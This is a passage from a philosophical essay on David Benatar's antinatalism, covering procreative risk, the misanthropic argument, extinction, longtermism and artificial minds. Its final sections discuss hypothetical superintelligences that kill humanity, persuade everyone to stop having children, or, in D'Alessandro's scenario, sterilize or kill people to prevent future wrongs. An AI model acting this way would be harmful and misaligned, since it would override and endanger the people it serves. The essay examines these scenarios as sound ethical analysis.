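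The example of the slave shows that being content with one's life doesn't guarantee that it is good. DeGrazia can accept this, because he claims only that contentment counts for a good deal. The example also includes things that are objectionable in themselves, such as the engineer's motives and the slavery. More importantly, Benatar stipulates that the slave suffers greatly. To apply the example to ordinary people, he has to show that they also suffer greatly, which requires the evidence about pleasures, desires and objective goods. If our lives are bad, being built to like them would explain why we like them anyway.

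### Taking the risk for somebody else

Benatar argues that even if many lives are good, nobody can be sure which children will have good lives, so he compares procreation to Russian roulette with the gun pointed at somebody else. In *'We Are Creatures That Should Not Exist'* (2015), he gives the example of cancer, which 40% of men and 37% of women in Britain develop at some point, and calls it reckless to impose such odds on another person.

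These are the odds of suffering a serious harm, however, which doesn't always make a life bad. Many people develop cancer only after decades they were glad to have. The relevant risk is that a child's life will contain too little good to make up for the bad. DeGrazia thinks prospective parents can often predict with reasonable confidence that their child's life will contain enough. But they can't always predict this, and presumably few parents of the people in Kahneman's unhappy minority expected their children to be unhappy. People who think that no amount of good for one child can justify misery for another will find this risk the most persuasive part of Benatar's argument, and it doesn't depend on the rest of us being deluded about our lives.

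### The misanthropic argument

Benatar's other argument is based on what the child will do rather than on the child's welfare. *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism* (Benatar, 2015) presents it as follows.

1. We have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes, and will probably go on causing, vast amounts of suffering and death.
2. Humans are such a species.
3. We therefore have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

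A presumptive duty is one that holds unless there is a good enough reason to set it aside. To support the first premise, Benatar argues that we would condemn anyone who bred an animal as destructive as human beings.

Benatar supports the second premise with a long list of genocide, murder, rape, torture and slavery, along with lesser vices such as lying and ingratitude. People still kill each other in large numbers. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 homicides in 2021, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded roughly 160,000 deaths from organized violence in 2024. Together, though, these amount to about one in a hundred deaths worldwide, and most people never kill anybody.

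Far more people take part in killing animals. Benatar wrote that 63 billion land animals and about 104 billion aquatic animals are killed each year. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization now puts the first figure above 80 billion, or about ten animals for every person alive. The second figure was much too low. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimate that between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish were caught annually in the first two decades of this century, not counting farmed fish. Benatar estimates that an average meat-eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime.

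The argument depends mainly on harm to animals. It won't much move readers who think a chicken's suffering matters very little, but it poses a serious problem for anyone who thinks that suffering matters even a hundredth as much as a person's, because so many animals are harmed and nearly every new person can be expected to add to the harm.

### Can a good child override the presumption?

Benatar holds that the presumptive duty not to have children is "very rarely if ever defeated". Some children grow up to do more good than harm, and parents might hope to have one of them. But he argues that the good a child does would have to outweigh all the harm the child does to people, animals and the environment, and he doubts that saving two lives would make up for one murder. He also does not count benefits to future generations, because they would not exist to need them if everyone fulfilled this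 duty.

This last argument doesn't work. Benatar told Farsight that it would be naive to expect everyone to stop having children, so we should look after the interests of those who will exist anyway. A doctor born next year will have patients born that year too, and there is no reason to leave those patients out.

The presumption also looks weaker for a particular couple. The worst things people have done, such as genocide, are poor evidence of what their child will do. The child is much more likely to eat meat, since most people do, but the couple might be vegans who intend to raise a vegan. Even though the child may not remain one, the harm they should expect it to do is well below average, so Benatar's argument about the species gives them much less reason to remain childless than it gives their neighbours. It is better understood as an argument against having children who will live as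 most people now live.

### Wild animals

A more troubling objection is that people may prevent more animal suffering than they cause. Humans turn forests and grasslands into fields and cities, many of which support fewer wild animals. Most animals that have many offspring lose nearly all of them to hunger, disease or predators within days or weeks. If such short lives contain more suffering than pleasure, having fewer humans could mean more suffering overall. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, has tentatively concluded that humanity does reduce the total, mainly by lowering the number of insects and other small creatures.

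Benatar cannot easily reply that wild animals have good lives, since he thinks that coming into existence harms every sentient being. He could say that we are responsible for the suffering we cause and not for what happens in nature. But he allows in principle that the good people do can outweigh the harm, and on his view preventing billions of bad lives would be an enormous good, even if nobody intended it. His example of the destructive animal also becomes less clear, because we might hesitate to condemn the breeder if the animal spared far more creatures than it hurt.

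The estimates are very uncertain. Nobody knows whether insects feel anything, and farming, fertilizer and a warmer climate increase the numbers of some species while reducing others. The suffering of caged hens is much better established. Anyone who gives no weight to insects can reasonably conclude from the hens' suffering that one more human being adds to the suffering in the world. For those who give insects even a little weight, it is unclear whether one more person adds to that suffering or reduces it.

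## What follows for human extinction, the far future and artificial minds

If it is wrong to create any new people, humanity ought to die out. Benatar accepts this conclusion, though many philosophers would take it as a sign of a mistake in the argument. He told Farsight that a world without humans or other sentient life would be much better than the present one. He also thinks that, other things being equal, extinction would be better sooner than later, because fewer people would come into existence.

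Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, points out that antinatalists must say it is wrong to choose survival over extinction even if the additional people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. *Against Anti-natalism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a playground full of happy children, one of whom scrapes her knee and soon recovers. An antinatalist has to prefer a barren planet to one with this playground.

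Benatar answers that nobody on the barren planet would be missing out. He told The Ethics Centre that some people find antinatalism unthinkable partly because they "cannot correctly imagine" a world without sentient life. He may be right, but antinatalists can also imagine it incorrectly. Someone who pictures an empty planet as peaceful has probably imagined an observer there to enjoy the peace.

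Human extinction wouldn't leave the planet empty, because wild animals would remain, possibly in greater numbers. When Dierna (2024) asked about this in *Debating Anti-Natalism*, Benatar replied that humans drive other species to extinction in ways that cause a great deal of suffering, and that long-term calculations of this kind leave "too much scope for error". He would rather concentrate on the reproduction that people control, both their own and that of the animals they breed. This is sensible, but if nobody can do the calculations, Benatar's position is easier to defend when he says only that extinction would spare future people.

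### Dying-extinction and killing-extinction

Benatar distinguishes dying-extinction, in which a species ends because no new members come into existence, from killing-extinction, in which something kills the existing members. He accepts only dying-extinction. Everyone now alive will die either way, but killing people cuts short lives that may be worth continuing.

A dying-extinction can also be objectionable. If every government secretly sterilized its citizens, humanity would die out without anyone being killed. Benatar would oppose this because he rejects coercion. He could welcome only an extinction that people chose, and he doesn't expect them to choose it. He told Dierna that most of the worldwide fall in birth rates has nothing to do with antinatalist principles, and that people kept having children through long periods of terrible conditions.

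### The last generations

Even voluntary extinction would be hard on the last generations. As the population aged, there would be fewer and fewer people to grow food, run hospitals and look after the old. The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) that the last generations would also suffer psychologically, because they couldn't console each other, as people in ordinary disasters can, with the thought that it isn't the end of the world. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that knowing humanity was ending would leave many people despondent and detached from much of what they value.

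Benatar therefore considers a phased extinction, in which some people continue to have children for a time so that the population shrinks gradually. He still regards each of these births as a harm to the child, but one that might prevent greater harm to others. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the eight billion people alive today would be followed by roughly eight billion more. If each were a tenth of the size, fewer than one billion more would follow, but each generation would have to support ten times its own number of elders. A more gradual decline requires more births, and there would still be a last generation. Its main advantage is that far fewer people would be alive at the end.

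*The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (Quillette, 2018) objects that Benatar treats the final population as a single block and ignores who would bear the burden. The criticism is fair, because only wealthy old people could pay the few remaining nurses, and the suffering would fall mainly on the poor. This is a reason to plan the decline carefully, but it does not show that people ought to keep humanity going indefinitely.

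Benatar denies that the suffering of the last people justifies indefinite procreation. He calls such procreation "a kind of Ponzi scheme", in which each generation has to create another generation of sufferers to avoid the suffering of being last. Since life on Earth will end one day anyway, having more children only passes that suffering on to later people. Phased extinction would create a few more people to limit the total suffering, much as an orderly winding-up of a Ponzi scheme would let in a few more investors to limit the total losses.

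The Ponzi comparison assumes that each new generation loses by joining. If most people's lives are good for them, procreation is more like a pension system, in which the young support the old and most contributors do well. Some generation will still be the last, but the earlier ones will not have been cheated. The comparison is therefore a good answer to people who already accept that life is a harm and want to have children for the sake of the old, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept that life is a harm.

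### If AI killed everyone

Some researchers fear that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could kill everybody. Torres is sceptical that this will happen but uses the scenario to compare views about extinction, separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it causes suffering or cuts lives short, but people disagree about the state that follows.

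On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process of going extinct matters, so a painless and voluntary extinction would not be bad. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, because it rules out future happiness, knowledge or art. On pro-extinctionist views such as Benatar's, being extinct is better than continuing to exist. Torres also imagines a superintelligence that kills nobody but persuades everyone, with good arguments, that Benatar is right.

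| | AI kills everyone | AI persuades everyone to stop having children | The world afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equivalence views** | Very bad | Not bad | Neither good nor bad |
| **Further-loss views** | Very bad | Very bad | A great loss |
| **Most pro-extinctionist views** | Very bad | Good | Better than if humanity had survived |

All three groups would consider a catastrophe worse the more people it killed, and would disagree only about the last death. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing all of it is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only killing everyone would rule out all future generations. Benatar would agree that killing the last 1% would make a vast difference to the future, but he would consider the absence of future generations an improvement.

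Torres suggests that Benatar would call the empty world positively good, not merely better. This probably overstates Benatar's view, since he uses "good" here only to mean better than the alternative.

Benatar can therefore condemn the AI's killings without contradicting himself. But his view still has the awkward implication that, if another 500 trillion people would otherwise have lived, the AI would have prevented more than 60,000 harmful lives for every person it killed. Benatar isn't a utilitarian, so he can say that killing people violates their rights however many harmful lives this prevents. That explains why nobody may bring about such a catastrophe, but it is less clear why an antinatalist should try to stop an asteroid, which violates nobody's rights.

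Benatar could answer that we ought to rescue people who exist, and that whoever has children afterwards is responsible for harming them. A doctor who saves a patient's life is not usually to blame for what the patient does next. But Benatar can foresee that the survivors will go on having children. Longtermists expect the future population to be enormous, and the larger it is, the harder it is to ignore when deciding whether to rescue people.

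### The longtermist case for survival

The figure of 500 trillion comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who assumed in 1983 that humanity would last another ten million years at a steady population, with each person living for a century. According to Torres, some longtermists estimate that there could be at least 10^58 digital minds if people settled other galaxies and ran such minds on computers.

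Many longtermists accept something like the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being overall. On this view, happy lives add value, so extinction would be an immense loss even if nobody suffered. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick drew this conclusion in the nineteenth century. He saw nothing wrong with celibacy as such, but said that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", whereas Benatar thinks everyone has a duty not to have children.

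A large number of future people makes survival more important on the total view only if the average life is good. If every life is a harm, as Benatar claims, the same number makes survival a disaster, and settling the galaxy would be the worst thing humanity could do. The same is true on the total view if lives contain more bad than good, so a longtermist needs a reason to expect the future to be good.

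In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill argues that we should expect the future to be good on the whole. He allows that the worst future people could create may be worse than the best is good. But he thinks a future close to the best is much more likely than one close to the worst, because people often pursue good things for their own sake and seldom pursue bad things that way. Someone may build a hospital to help people, while even most cruel people harm others to get something else, such as power or revenge.

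MacAskill's argument is a good reason to think that nobody will deliberately create the worst possible world. It is less reassuring about harm that people cause without aiming at it. Farmers keep hens in cages because customers want cheap eggs, not because they want the hens to suffer, and this has produced suffering on an enormous scale. A richer society could afford to stop, but it could also cause more harm of the same kind before anyone objected. The argument therefore makes a good future more likely than it would otherwise seem, but we still can't safely assume one.

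It also won't persuade anyone who accepts Benatar's asymmetry argument. But if Mogensen is right that the argument fails for happy lives, Benatar has to rely on the claim that most lives are bad. The evidence about how people value their days supports MacAskill over Benatar on that claim, at least for human beings.

Longtermists can appeal to more than happiness. Torres lists other losses, such as the end of art and science, unfinished projects that span generations, and the disappearance of what may be the only moral agents in the universe. Benatar told Farsight that we may feel sentimental about our legacies ending, but that this would not be bad for the people who might have existed. That is true, but someone can regret the loss of music without thinking about those people. Scheffler argues that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, and people who exist now have such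 values. Their disappointment matters even on Benatar's terms, though he would deny that it justifies harming others.

### Waiting for painless lives

Benatar argues that the prospect of technology removing most suffering would not justify having children in the meantime. Farsight's interviewer had asked him about an implant that would let people know they were injured without feeling pain. For nearly all of history, people had children knowing that any necessary tooth extraction or amputation would be done without anaesthesia. Benatar imagines an ancient optimist who defends this by predicting that anaesthesia will eventually arrive, and asks whether the prediction could really justify "procreation for generation upon generation until we reach that point".

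It surely could not have done so on its own. Surgeons began to use ether widely only in the 1840s, and a child who lost a leg in ancient Rome gained nothing from ether. Benatar is right that people should not have to endure terrible lives just so that others can have better ones later.

Ancient parents did not need the prediction, however, if their children's lives were good enough without anaesthesia. Many of those lives were short and painful, and perhaps a large proportion were not good enough. But that is a judgement about the lives themselves, and it could be different for children born today, who have anaesthesia and much else. The example works well against somebody who concedes that present lives are bad and hopes for better ones, but MacAskill concedes this only about a minority of them.

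Benatar also considers a painless life no better than never existing, so in his view creating such lives could not compensate for the suffering on the way to the painless future. A longtermist would count billions of such lives as a very great gain.

### Suffering-focused ethics

Some people who give priority to preventing suffering hold views close to Benatar's. Knutsson, a philosopher who writes about suffering, holds that the best possible population size is zero. He goes further than Benatar by denying that positive welfare exists. Others share much of the concern about suffering but doubt that antinatalism is a good cause to campaign for.

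Vinding (2021), in *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, thinks it would be a suspicious coincidence if persuading people not to have children turned out to be the best way to reduce suffering for all sentient beings. Gregory Lewis has called this kind of coincidence "suspicious convergence". For example, someone who decides that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts, and then claims that it is also the best way to improve human welfare, has probably not looked hard for alternatives. Vinding is doubtful partly because fewer people might mean more suffering among wild animals.

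Vinding's more important argument is about the far future, where he thinks the greatest danger is that people will create new sources of suffering on a huge scale or fail to reduce existing suffering when they could. He recommends working on those risks directly, cooperating with people who hold other values, and making the case against wild-animal suffering. He grants that antinatalists probably do some good by drawing attention to how much suffering matters.

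His argument implies that preventing the worst futures may require people. An antinatalist campaign will not persuade everyone, and those it does persuade are likely to be unusually worried about suffering. If they have no children while others keep having them, fewer people in the future may share that worry. This effect could be small, since children often reject their parents' values and childless people have more time for campaigning. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a smaller population would be kinder.

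None of this shows that procreation is permissible. Someone could agree with Benatar that having children is wrong and with Vinding that there are better things to campaign about. Since Benatar also wants to look after the people who will exist anyway, he and Vinding disagree less about what to do now than their attitudes to extinction suggest.

### Creating artificial minds

Benatar told Dierna that his arguments apply to all sentient beings. They should therefore apply to artificial minds (computer-based beings with good and bad experiences), if anyone can create them. Benatar does not appear to have discussed artificial minds, but other philosophers have extended his arguments to them.

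In *Anti‐natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2021), Bartlomiej Chomański examines three arguments against creating AI that might be conscious and concludes that each, applied consistently, would also make it morally problematic to have children. Suppose someone objects to creating an AI because it might suffer and can't consent to that risk. The same objection applies to having a baby.

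Chomański also argues that antinatalists could permit the creation of some artificial minds. Under Benatar's asymmetry, coming into existence harms only beings that will suffer. Every child will suffer, but engineers might conceivably build a mind that enjoys things and has no bad experiences. The misanthropic argument could still count against building it, since a mind that never suffers may cause others to suffer.

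The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks governments should fund research into whether a self-conscious AI could be reliably free of suffering. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), he favours a moratorium on attempts to create artificial consciousness until we know the answer. Software is easy to copy, so a single mistake could produce an enormous number of suffering minds.

Lang argues that it is wrong to create sentient AI but ordinarily permissible to have children. Parents can reasonably expect their child to one day endorse having been created, without being deluded, but we cannot expect this of an AI. The difference is plausible for now, since people have long experience of human children and none of artificial minds. But developers might be able to design an AI to endorse its existence. Benatar's example of the contented slave would then become a practical worry,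 because the endorsement would be very weak evidence of how the AI's life was going.

Artificial minds also raise a problem for people who think that happy lives add value. A computer might support beings whose interests are greater than ours in quality or number, and on the total view there could be a strong case for creating them even at humanity's expense. Conklin, in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, uses an antinatalist argument to conclude instead that we are obliged not to create them, because of the danger to their survival and ours. An antinatalist can reject the case for creating them more simply, by denying that anyone loses out if they never exist.

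### Could future minds justify having children now?

In *Future minds and a new challenge to anti-natalism*, Deke Caiñas Gould (2021) uses the prospect of artificial minds to argue against antinatalism. Gould suggests that future minds might be so unlike ours that coming into existence would not harm them. Humanity may therefore have an obligation not to die out until it has made sure that they emerge. People would have to keep having children for a while, but the good of the later minds might outweigh the harm.

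In *Future minds are not a challenge to anti‐natalism*, Kirk Lougheed (2023) replied that this misunderstands the asymmetry. He argues that creating a person is unjustified if that person will experience any harm at all, so procreation remains wrong now whatever it may lead to. His version is stricter than Benatar's, which allows other people's interests to outweigh a small harm.

A better answer for Benatar is that, even if the future minds would be perfectly happy, nobody would be deprived if they never existed. Their happiness therefore gives us no reason to create them and cannot outweigh harm to human children. He gives the same reply about anaesthesia, and it works if the asymmetry holds. It would not work if the future minds were going to relieve the suffering of beings who will exist anyway, such as wild animals. Benatar would then have to weigh one harm against another, as he does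 with phased extinction.

### A superintelligence that agrees with Benatar

Metzinger also imagines a benevolent superintelligence that knows more about ethics and human psychology than we do. It finds that people's lives contain more suffering than they realize, and that an "existence bias" inherited from evolution prevents them from seeing this. It concludes that it would be best for humanity to end peacefully by having no more children. Metzinger offers this as a thought experiment, not a prediction, and wants readers to consider how they would argue against such a machine.

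In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor responds that there is probably no single correct way to teach an AI ethics. An AI that inferred our values from our choices would never conclude that our wish to survive is a bias. One that worked out what we would want on reflection might, depending on how its designers defined reflection. The AI's conclusion would therefore depend partly on its designers' choices. Gloor would prefer a future with comparatively little suffering that people with many different values could support, which probably rules out universal antinatalism.

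The thought experiment also assumes that the machine would do no more than persuade people. D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI with strict rules against causing harm might go further. If it expected people to use it to help create vast numbers of new minds, it might sterilize or even kill everyone to prevent this, depending on how it understood its duty to avoid doing wrong in future. Benatar's objections to coercion and killing would rule out both, but only if the designers had built those objections into the machine.
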